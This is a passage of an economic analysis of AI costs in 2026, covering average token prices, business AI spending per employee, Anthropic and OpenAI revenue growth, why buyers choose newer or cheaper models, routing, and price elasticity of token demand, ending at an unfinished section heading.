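Ramp's average token price comes from a narrower sample than "American businesses" suggests. According to Ramp (2026), its AI adoption statistics cover more than 85,000 firms, but its token prices come only from firms that use its Token Spend Management product. The product imports usage and billing records directly from AI providers. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* that Ramp developed it with more than 1,300 businesses that handle over 100 trillion tokens a month. At 68 cents per million, 100 trillion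 tokens would cost about $68 million.

Ramp says this group is not representative of all AI spending on its platform, although the results point in the same direction. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, adds in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the group leans slightly more towards technology companies. Firms that sign up for a tool to monitor their AI costs may also work harder than others to reduce them, so the average price could have fallen less for other firms.

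Another index shows a similar fall. In October, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by token volume, had dropped 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1. By then, Ramp's index was 48% below its peak.

The direction of the average price is clearer than its exact level. Phillips gives Ramp's peak as $1.22 in late February, while Roytburg gives $1.15 in March. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) puts the April average at 72 cents, which is hard to reconcile with either peak. Ramp's later figures also vary a lot. Its combined price for OpenAI and Anthropic was 76 cents in late September, which is higher than Roytburg's figure for early September. Four weeks later it was 56 cents, a drop of 27%. But Ramp's totals for all providers show tokens rising 37.1% and spending rising 8.9%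 between the same two weeks, which implies that the average price fell 21%. In November, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) also put the latest monthly fall at 21%.

From January 2025 to April 2026, the firms Ramp tracked increased their token use 11-fold and their spending sixfold, so their average price per token fell by about 46%. The average list price rose slightly over much the same period. Buyers can pay less in several ways while list prices hold steady.

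**Caching** probably makes the largest difference. In April 2026, Ramp's customers paid an average of 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced Anthropic model with a list price of $3.00 for input. Output costs more, so the average would have been above $3.00 without discounts. Ramp attributes the gap to caching, and says that cached input can exceed 80% of all input in work that reuses the same material but is below 20% when every input is new. Large customers may also get volume discounts, but Ramp does not say how much these contribute.

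Using **cheaper models** also lowers the average price. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies now set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, although Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) notes that it was still higher than at the start of July.

By a rough estimate, that shift away from frontier models explains little of the 41% fall in the average price. In April, premium models took 45.8% of tokens and 55.9% of the cost, so a premium token cost 1.5 times as much as other tokens. If frontier tokens also cost 1.5 times as much as the rest, the drop in their share from 53% to 45% would have lowered the average price by only about 3%. Even if they cost three times as much, the effect would have been about 8%. Firms may have saved more by switching models within each group.

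Price cuts seem to have mattered more in late summer. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Between August 1 and early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. If each company's share of tokens stayed the same, more than half of the fall since March happened in those few weeks. Zhu's data stop in July, which helps explain why his results differ from Ramp's. Even with later data, an index like his would have missed most of the effect, because it gives 295 listings equal weight. An 80% cut to one listing lowers the average by about half a per cent, but a firm that spent a tenth of its budget on that model would save 8%.

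Sources disagree about the role of open-weight models. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that the fall came partly from customers moving from frontier models to open ones. Ramp found that at most 6.4% of businesses that spend money on AI use open models. Its price index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so open models can't lower it directly. Open models may still have pushed those two companies to cut prices.

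Cheaper hardware probably doesn't explain the fall in token prices. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported in late November that the cost of renting AI chips had risen that year while token prices fell. So providers must have been getting more tokens from each chip or accepting lower margins, unless the fall came mostly from buyers choosing cheaper models and reusing more cached text.

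A lower average price does not always save the buyer money. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that the growing use of agents is lowering the average because long sessions contain large amounts of cheap cached text. Suppose a model costs $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A developer who sends 100,000 new tokens and receives 10,000 pays 45 cents, an average of $4.09 per million. If an agent does the work and also rereads 2 million cached tokens, the average price falls by 88% to 50 cents per million, but the bill more than doubles to $1.05.

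## Is spending per user rising, and for whom?

Whether AI spending per user has risen depends partly on who counts as a user. A company's AI spending can be divided by all its employees or only by those who use AI, and ChatGPT's revenue is far lower per user than per paying subscriber. The evidence is strongest for companies and limited for everyone else.

### Companies

In June 2026, Ramp began publishing AI spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) used card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. The top 1% of firms by this measure spent $7,449 per employee per month, the top 10% spent $611, and the median firm spent $11.38.

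Each group's figure is a median, so $7,449 is the figure for a firm in the middle of the top 1%, one that outspends about 99.5% of the sample. According to TechInformed, the spending covers subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, API tokens and rented computing power. Ramp divides the total by all employees, including those who never use AI.

Spending per employee can overstate spending per user at a small AI company. If a ten-person firm sells an AI service that uses $100,000 of tokens a month, it spends $10,000 per employee, even though most of the users are its customers. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and some of them probably fit this pattern.

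Employees still seem to start most of the work. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents working around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. Businesses' ordinary card purchases follow almost the same weekly pattern as their token use, with 6.5% on Sundays. Dividing AI spending by the number of employees is therefore reasonable for most firms, even if it misleads for some.

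Ramp has published figures for several months since:

| Month in 2026 | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,976 (first published as $7,400) |
| August | | | $7,205 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

Between May and October, monthly AI spending per employee rose 43% at the median firm (about $5), 31% in the top 10% (about $190) and 37% in the top 1% (about $2,750). Kharazian calls growth outside the top 1% sluggish. That is fair in dollar terms, since the median firm still spends less per employee than one ordinary subscription costs.

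The steepest growth came early in the year. According to 方 (2026), in *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍*, a Taiwanese news report on Ramp's data, spending per employee in the top 1% tripled between January and October. That implies spending of about $3,400 in January, with growth of about 22% a month up to May and 6.5% a month afterwards. Spending doubles in three and a half months at the first rate and in eleven months at the second.

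These rates are approximate because the top 1% is a small group and Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. Ramp first reported a 9.7% fall for the top 1% in August, but it had just raised July's figure by about 8%. A similar percentage increase to August's figure would reduce the fall to less than 3%. Kharazian's figures for October imply about $9,400 in September, 30% more than Ramp first reported for August, so later revisions may well have shrunk or removed the August drop. The top 1% may also consist of different firms from month to month.

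Executives at a broader set of firms also expected AI spending to rise. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March survey that asked what each firm had spent on AI in 2025 and would spend in 2026. The average was $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, a rise of about 50%. These amounts are larger than the firms' payments for AI models because they include hardware, training and IT support as well as software. The 2026 figure is also a forecast, made before many companies began to cut back in the summer.

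More than half of the firms surveyed expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026. Ramp's median for October comes to $196 a year, which is close even though the two sources count different things. The survey's average is ten times as high because a few firms expect to spend so much, even after the researchers limited the effect of the most extreme 1% of answers. Without that adjustment, the average would have been $3,108. Expected spending varies by industry, from nearly $900 per employee in manufacturing to $3,470 in professional and business services.

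Token bills have grown faster than total AI spending. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. The match with Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in cost is a coincidence. Another Ramp estimate, the sixfold rise from January 2025 to April 2026, is much lower despite covering a longer period, so the rate depends heavily on which firms are in the sample.

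Part of this growth comes from a change in billing. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, reports that providers are replacing companies' fixed monthly fees with charges based on use. A firm that switches from subscriptions to paying by the token will show a large rise in token spending even if its total bill hardly changes. The total can also rise a lot. Roni Karp, who runs the cloud-management company Wiv, told Daly that companies used to pay $20 or $100 per person and that developers' tools now cost $800 or $1,000 a month. His company may benefit from customers' worries about rising bills, and he cited no sample, but his figures are well within the range that Ramp found.

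### Uber's budget and the end of "tokenmaxxing"

The best-known overrun was at Uber, which used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Other reports describe it as Uber's whole AI budget. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer who uses both Claude Code and a rival such as Cursor can therefore spend $3,000 a month. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) gives the limit as $1,500 per employee, which understates it for anyone who uses two tools.

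Uber spent its yearly budget for AI tools in four months, which is three times the planned rate. We can't tell from this how much its spending rose from the year before, because the budget may have been too low. Willison (2026) argues in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that the overrun wasn't surprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Growth in the number of users may also explain part of the overrun. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that 95% of Uber's engineers use such tools, but without an earlier figure we can't separate the effect of new users from that of higher spending by existing ones.

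Landymore lists more extreme cases, including an employee who spent over $150,000 in a month and an unnamed company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month. The second figure calls for some caution, because it would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly a third of its monthly average in the first. Journalists pick such cases because they are unusual, so they don't indicate what a typical employee spends. They do show that paying by the token puts no upper limit on a user's bill, and that some companies found their bills large enough to impose a limit themselves.

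Some employers had encouraged the spending. In spring 2026, technology executives praised employees for using as many tokens as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". ABC News quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 of tokens. That would be about $20,800 a month, twice what Ramp's top 1% spent per employee in October. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. Axios reports that Amazon closed a leaderboard after employees climbed it by giving AI pointless tasks. Such tasks raise spending per employee even though there is no real demand for the work.

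By July, enthusiasm for heavy AI spending was fading. Jue Wang of Bain told the Associated Press that token costs at the large businesses she advises had been doubling almost every other month, and that many were looking more closely at what they got in return. Doubling every two months would multiply a bill by 64 in a year. Even spending by Ramp's top 1% grew far more slowly than that in the first half of the year, so her clients may have started from small bills or had a short burst of growth. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was hard to link higher spending on Claude to more value for customers.

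The cutbacks seem to have slowed the growth in company spending without reversing it. Total AI spending among Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, only 1.65% above September. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and they spend less than they did at their summer peak even though they use AI more. Customer support has offset some of that drop, with its share rising from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Much of that money may pay for chatbots that answer customers, so part of the recent rise in spending per employee may come from customers using the company's AI.

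### What AI companies' revenues add

The AI companies' own accounts cover many more customers than Ramp does, but total revenue grows both when customers spend more and when new customers arrive:

revenue growth = growth in customers × growth in revenue per customer

Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure is from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the 2026 figure is from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

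*Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then, counting any who left as paying nothing. If the figure applies to all customers and to quarterly revenue, the customers behind the original $1.4 billion now pay about $12.6 billion, and newer customers pay the other $4.4 billion. By this rough estimate, existing customers would account for about 70% of the increase.

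That estimate is fragile because companies often calculate retention over a different period or for only some of their customers, and either would change the split. Customers are also only a rough proxy for users. A business that buys Claude for 5,000 employees instead of 500 is still one customer, and its bill could rise tenfold with no change in spending per employee.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they paid $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average. Roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26% of revenue, or about $230 each on average. Average revenue per customer could therefore rise a lot while spending by the vast majority of customers barely changed.

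We estimate that OpenAI's monthly revenue per weekly user, counting people on free plans, roughly doubled in a year, from about $1.60 to $3.30. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier. The number of weekly ChatGPT users rose by a factor of about 1.4, from about 700 million in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), to more than a billion in August 2026, according to Sacra. On a logarithmic scale, higher revenue per user accounts for about two thirds of the revenue growth.

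But the $3.30 includes OpenAI's revenue from company contracts and from sales to developers through its API, so it isn't what an average person pays for ChatGPT. If that business revenue grew faster than revenue from consumer subscriptions, revenue per ChatGPT user would rise even if every consumer paid the same as before.

The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable either. When a customer buys through a partner, such as a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full sale, while OpenAI does not. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) reports that a widely cited figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method. Anthropic's method comes closer to measuring what users spend. The difference affects each company's growth rate less than its revenue total, unless the share of sales through partners changes.

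Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sacra reports that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them revenue would have grown about 52%, so the cuts explain little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker quarter partly to rivals' better models and mentions claims that summer holidays also reduced use. Customers moving some of their work to another provider would slow Anthropic's revenue growth even if their total spending stayed the same.

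OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company says it is "rapidly growing". If total revenue was flat, revenue per user could have risen over those two months only if ChatGPT lost users.

Two months is a short period, though, and annualised revenue magnifies brief changes. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 (Willison, 2026). If OpenAI does something similar, a few quiet days around Thanksgiving would noticeably lower its annual figure. Ramp has seen business spending on AI dip in November and December before. Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, which also suggests slow growth.

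### Consumers

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that most generative AI tools "remain free or close to it". It also estimates that American users' consumer surplus from generative AI, the value they get beyond what they pay, rose from $112 billion a year to $172 billion by early 2026, and that the median value per user tripled. Consumers can therefore gain a lot from better AI without paying more.

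We can't test whether paying ChatGPT or Claude subscribers are spending more, because no public series tracks the average revenue per subscriber, the share of users who pay and the number of people on each plan through 2025 and 2026. Sacra reports that Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, but this includes business plans and has no matching subscriber count.

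The missing figures matter because different averages can move in opposite directions. An invented service has 1,000 users, of whom 50 pay $20 a month:

| | Monthly revenue | Per user | Per paying subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $1.00 | $20 |
| If 50 free users take a new $8 plan | $1,400 | $1.40 | $14 |
| If 5 subscribers move from $20 to $200 | $1,900 | $1.90 | $38 |

In the second row, revenue per user rises 40% while revenue per subscriber falls 30%, even though existing subscribers pay the same as before. In the third row, both averages almost double, although 45 of the 50 subscribers still pay the same amount. Both changes are plausible for real services, since OpenAI now has a cheaper plan called Go and Anthropic sells plans at $100 and $200 a month. Even a reliable figure for average revenue wouldn't show how the typical subscriber's spending changed unless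 we also knew how many people were on each plan.

There is better evidence that people use AI more often. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI data showing that near-daily use more than doubled. However, people who stay on a free or flat-fee plan pay nothing extra for using AI more often. Some may have subscribed or moved to a larger plan because their use increased, but the data on use don't show how many did.

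### Individual professionals

Freelancers, independent developers and others who pay for AI to do their own work are the hardest group to measure. Providers' accounts combine their payments with those of other subscribers, and Ramp's data covers only businesses. Anthropic's smaller customers paid about $19 a month on average over the year, close to the price of the basic paid Claude plan, but that average also includes consumers and small companies. It understates what active customers pay in a month because many joined partway through the year. There is no earlier figure to compare it with.

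Professionals have more ways to spend than ordinary subscribers. Besides taking larger plans, they can buy extra use once they reach their plan's limit, or pay for tokens directly. Some must now pay according to use. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, moved its coding assistant Copilot to usage-based billing, and Axios described users' shock at seeing what heavy use cost. A developer who hands long tasks to an agent every day can now pay far more than one who asks for an occasional suggestion. Higher bills are therefore likely for heavy users, but the complaints don't show how many people paid more.

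### Who is spending more?

**Companies** are spending more on AI per employee, and the evidence is strong. The increase is a few dollars a month at the typical firm and thousands at the heaviest spenders. Growth has slowed since the spring, and engineering teams have cut their spending from its peak.

**Individual professionals** who use coding agents heavily are probably spending more, because usage-based billing and larger plans let their bills rise with use. Nobody has measured how common these increases are, so this judgement is based mainly on how the pricing works.

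Average spending per **consumer** may be rising if more people subscribe or choose expensive plans. The typical consumer probably isn't spending more, because most tools are still free or nearly free. It is unknown whether the typical paying subscriber is spending more.

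## Why do buyers choose newer models and use more AI when older performance is cheap?

Buyers who could get last year's performance for a thirteenth of the price often choose a newer model instead and give it more work. These are separate decisions, and there is much better evidence about which model buyers choose than about how much they use it.

### Flagship prices

OpenAI's flagship cost about three times as much per token in November 2026 as in December 2025. These are list prices per million tokens:

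| Flagship | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | Spring 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $4 (September price) | $20 (September price) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
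| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The GPT-5.2 price comes from TestingCatalog, a news site, and the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 prices come from WaveSpeed's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped*. The other prices come from the companies' own pages, such as OpenAI's *API Pricing*. OpenAI calls its recent GPT-5.6 Sol pricing promotional, so the regular price was presumably higher.

OpenAI's flagship price rose from $4.81 to $16 per million tokens in eleven months, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Over a longer period, Anthropic's prices fell overall. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens at its release in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 cut the flagship price to $5 and $25 that November. Fable 5.2 costs 60% more than Opus 4.5 but about half as much as Opus 4.

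Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their flagship prices by 20% in November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported Anthropic's cut on November 9, and OpenAI's followed about a week later. OpenAI also lowered its flagship's cached input price from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, a bigger saving for customers whose agents reread the same material.

Part of the earlier rise came from companies adding new tiers above their existing ones. Sol was OpenAI's top tier until GPT-6 Astra arrived. In September, the price per token rose 150% for customers who always bought OpenAI's best model, but fell 50% for those who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to the next Sol model.

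### Cheaper models catch up quickly

GPT-6 Astra's lead over cheaper models was brief. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), by September 29 OpenAI had a model that scored one point lower on the Intelligence Index and cost less than a quarter as much per task. Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost.

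| Dearer model | Cheaper model | Cheaper model's result | Cheaper model's cost per task, as a share of the dearer model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | One point lower on the Intelligence Index | 22% ($0.72 against $3.26) |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Equal on the Intelligence Index | About 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | Higher on Agents' Last Exam | Just over 1% (OpenAI's estimate) |

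The first two rows come from an independent tester. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI chose both the benchmark and the rival model, so the comparison probably favors Luna.

GPT-6.2 Sol is the better choice for a buyer content with GPT-6 Astra's performance, unless the buyer's own work differs a lot from the tasks in the index. But by November, most of OpenAI's customers were choosing between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores five points higher for four times the price per token. When a cheap model matches the old flagship, a new flagship is usually on sale too.

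Even careful buyers can't always tell whether a more expensive model is better. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5.6 Sol, 61, at 2.5 times the price per token. In a separate set of programming tests, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cost about the same per task, and it scored two points higher. A programmer therefore got slightly better work for about the same money, while a buyer with more varied tasks may have paid more for no improvement. The firm's figures from four weeks later imply that Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points on the Intelligence Index, perhaps because the tests had changed.

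### When the dearer model is worth the money

The cost of the tokens is often small compared with the cost of a mistake. A better model saves money overall if

extra cost per task < reduction in failure rate × cost of a failure

In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $2.54 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. If Astra failed one percentage point less often on a company's work, it was worth the extra money only on tasks where a failure cost more than $254. If it failed five points less often, the threshold was about $51, or half an hour of a $100-an-hour engineer's time. A mistake in a published tax form can easily cost that much, unlike a badly sorted email.

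Cheaper models can't do some of the work that buyers want done. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, while Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, scored 21.3%. A client whose project only Fable can finish compares Fable's price with a freelancer's fee, so even a tenfold cut in the price of Opus wouldn't change the client's choice.

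The advantage varies greatly from task to task. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable scored about five points higher than Opus when graders used a fixed list of criteria, but slightly lower on a rating that ranks models against each other. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. If customers followed this advice, most of their requests would go to the cheaper models.

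### Habit, defaults and the effort of switching

To find the cheapest adequate model, a company has to test each candidate on its own tasks, rewrite its instructions and check that its software still works properly. A firm that spends $500 a month on AI has little reason to use two days of an engineer's time to cut that bill by $400, especially if an even cheaper model may appear next month.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, combines public data from OpenRouter with records of firms' use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the Azure firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the firms that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. The researchers interpret this as firms trying other models while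 doing their regular work with one.

When customers switch models, they often choose the next version from the same company. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models fell little. Customers later moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. Each time, they got a better model with little effort but paid nearly the same price per token, when they could have saved much more by choosing a cheaper model.

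Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 came out, although changing models on OpenRouter is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it seems to, that developers may have built their software around one model, or that customers may prefer qualities that benchmarks miss. The first two reasons keep buyers from saving money, but a customer who prefers the old model for good reason isn't overpaying.

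Defaults can also raise or lower spending, depending on who sets them and why. In an OpenAI list of rates, "GPT-6" refers to the cheaper Sol model and "GPT-6 Pro" to Astra, so a person who picks the plain name gets the cheaper model. Software companies can also steer users toward a model. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, the programming tool Roo Code offered it free, and the model gained a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week.

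### New models win, but mostly not the best ones

Buyers prefer new models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none had existed in February. Yet few of the tokens came from the most capable models. Demirer and colleagues gave each token the Intelligence Index score, from 0 to 1, of the model that processed it. The median score rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. The 90th percentile was only about 0.6, while the best model scored over 0.7.

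The type of work partly explains which models buyers choose. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. Translation customers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, while customers doing search-engine optimisation (helping websites rank higher in search results) paid $1.40. But capability can't be the only thing customers pay for, because models with the same score could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. In a regression, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models of equal intelligence.

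Despite that discount, closed models accounted for 55–75% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) put the average at 80%, with closed models costing six times as much as open ones. If both averages apply to the same tokens, closed models accounted for about 96% of spending (0.8 × 6, divided by 0.8 × 6 + 0.2). A small shift of tokens back to expensive models can therefore cancel the savings from heavy use of cheap ones.

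Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis developed the work into a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which uses the OpenRouter data. They write that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", in passages quoted by asator in the German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their paper *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 was fairly stable, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens before any caching discount. Buyers seem to have put most of the savings from the falling price of old performance into better models.

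OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, estimates that the service handles about 2% of the world's monthly AI tokens. Ramp's customers used frontier models more, for 45% of tokens in September 2026, but Ramp may define these models more broadly, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Neither source suggests that nearly all use goes to the best models.

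The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers whose models offer the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that models stay among the best for only a few months. The premium for a new level of performance is therefore short-lived, but buyers who always want the newest level will keep paying a premium.

### Sending routine work to cheaper models

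During 2026, more buyers began to divide their work among models, a practice called routing. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* says buyers used to send everything to frontier models and now match each job with a suitable model. DualEntry sells accounting software and cites few figures, but Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* also reports that developers are moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. According to Forkast, CNBC found in July that Chinese models handled 46% of the tokens American businesses used through OpenRouter.

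Buyers can route work so that a strong model plans it and a cheap model carries out the plan, as OpenAI suggests for programming. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra writes 10% of the output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol writes the rest. The average price is then $13 per million output tokens (0.1 × $40 + 0.9 × $10), 68% less than using Astra throughout, provided that splitting the work doesn't increase the total number of tokens.

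Another way is to try the cheap model first and call the expensive one only after a failure. At September's costs, if GPT-6.1 Sol failed on one task in five, the average cost would be

$0.72 + 0.2 × $3.26 = $1.37

This saves $1.89 per task compared with always using GPT-6 Astra, but someone or something has to notice the failures. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour does the extra checking, the saving is gone after 68 seconds per task. Routing therefore works best where software can check the work, for example by running a program's tests, and less well for legal advice or market research.

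Competition from cheap models also lowers the prices of other models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that pressure from Chinese open-weight models had increased when OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after launch. OpenAI said it cut the price because it had made its systems more efficient. Both explanations may be true, since lower costs make a price cut affordable and competition makes it harder to keep the savings as profit.

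### How a lower price affects total spending

A buyer who keeps the same model may still spend more after a price cut, by using it more. Economists measure this change in use with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. Elasticity is normally negative because people buy more when the price falls, but economists often drop the minus sign. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.5%.

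If the elasticity e is the same at every price, then

quantity = A × price^(−e)

spending = price × quantity = A × price^(1 − e)

where A is a constant that reflects everything else that affects demand. Everything depends on whether e is above or below 1. After a 13-fold price fall, the new price is 1/13 of the old one, so spending changes by a factor of (1/13)^(1 − e):

| Elasticity | Use after a 13-fold price fall | Spending |
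|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | Down 72% |
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as much | Down 40% |
| 1.0 | 13 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 16.8 times as much | Up 29% |
| 1.5 | 47 times as much | 3.6 times as much |

The formula explains the Jevons paradox, which Rogelberg (2026) applied to company AI bills in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the amount needed for a given job. The many new uses for cheaper steam power outweighed the saving on each one. The elasticity of demand for steam power, e, was above 1.

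Use rises in every row of the table, so growth in the number of tokens isn't evidence of a Jevons paradox, which requires use to grow by a larger factor than the cost per unit falls. For AI, computing power corresponds to coal, and total spending tracks it only if prices stay in line with costs. If providers cut prices by accepting lower margins, customers could use more computing power while spending less in total.

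### Why the estimates don't settle the question

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from day-to-day price changes. They compared hosts of the same open-weight model to see how each host's token sales changed with its price while the model's quality stayed constant. Their 32,539 observations gave an elasticity of 1.08 when they controlled for the date and the model. It was 1.11 in their preferred version, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

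These numbers measure demand for individual hosts, so the slight rise in spending they suggest after a price cut may not apply to AI as a whole. When one host becomes cheaper, some of its new business comes from other hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens at $1 per million. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more, an elasticity of about 1.1. If it takes all 11 million extra tokens in sales from its rival, customers still use 200 million tokens, but their total spending falls from $200 to $188.90.

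For this reason, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is well below their estimates and that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi also finds an elasticity of almost exactly 1 on OpenRouter and similarly concludes that price competition there is zero-sum.

The 1.11 estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54. Over a 13-fold price fall, spending would fall 56% at the low end of that interval and rise fourfold at the high end. Some of the response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from people, because the software can choose the host automatically and takes price into account.

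The time horizon may matter more than any of this. A firm won't redesign its customer service because a host's price drops 10% in a day, but it may do so after prices have fallen 90% over two years. Demirer and colleagues say their results don't rule out a Jevons paradox in the longer run. The abstract of the 2026 journal article reports no elasticity, so the published evidence on this point is still the working paper's short-run estimate.

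### The discounts of summer 2026

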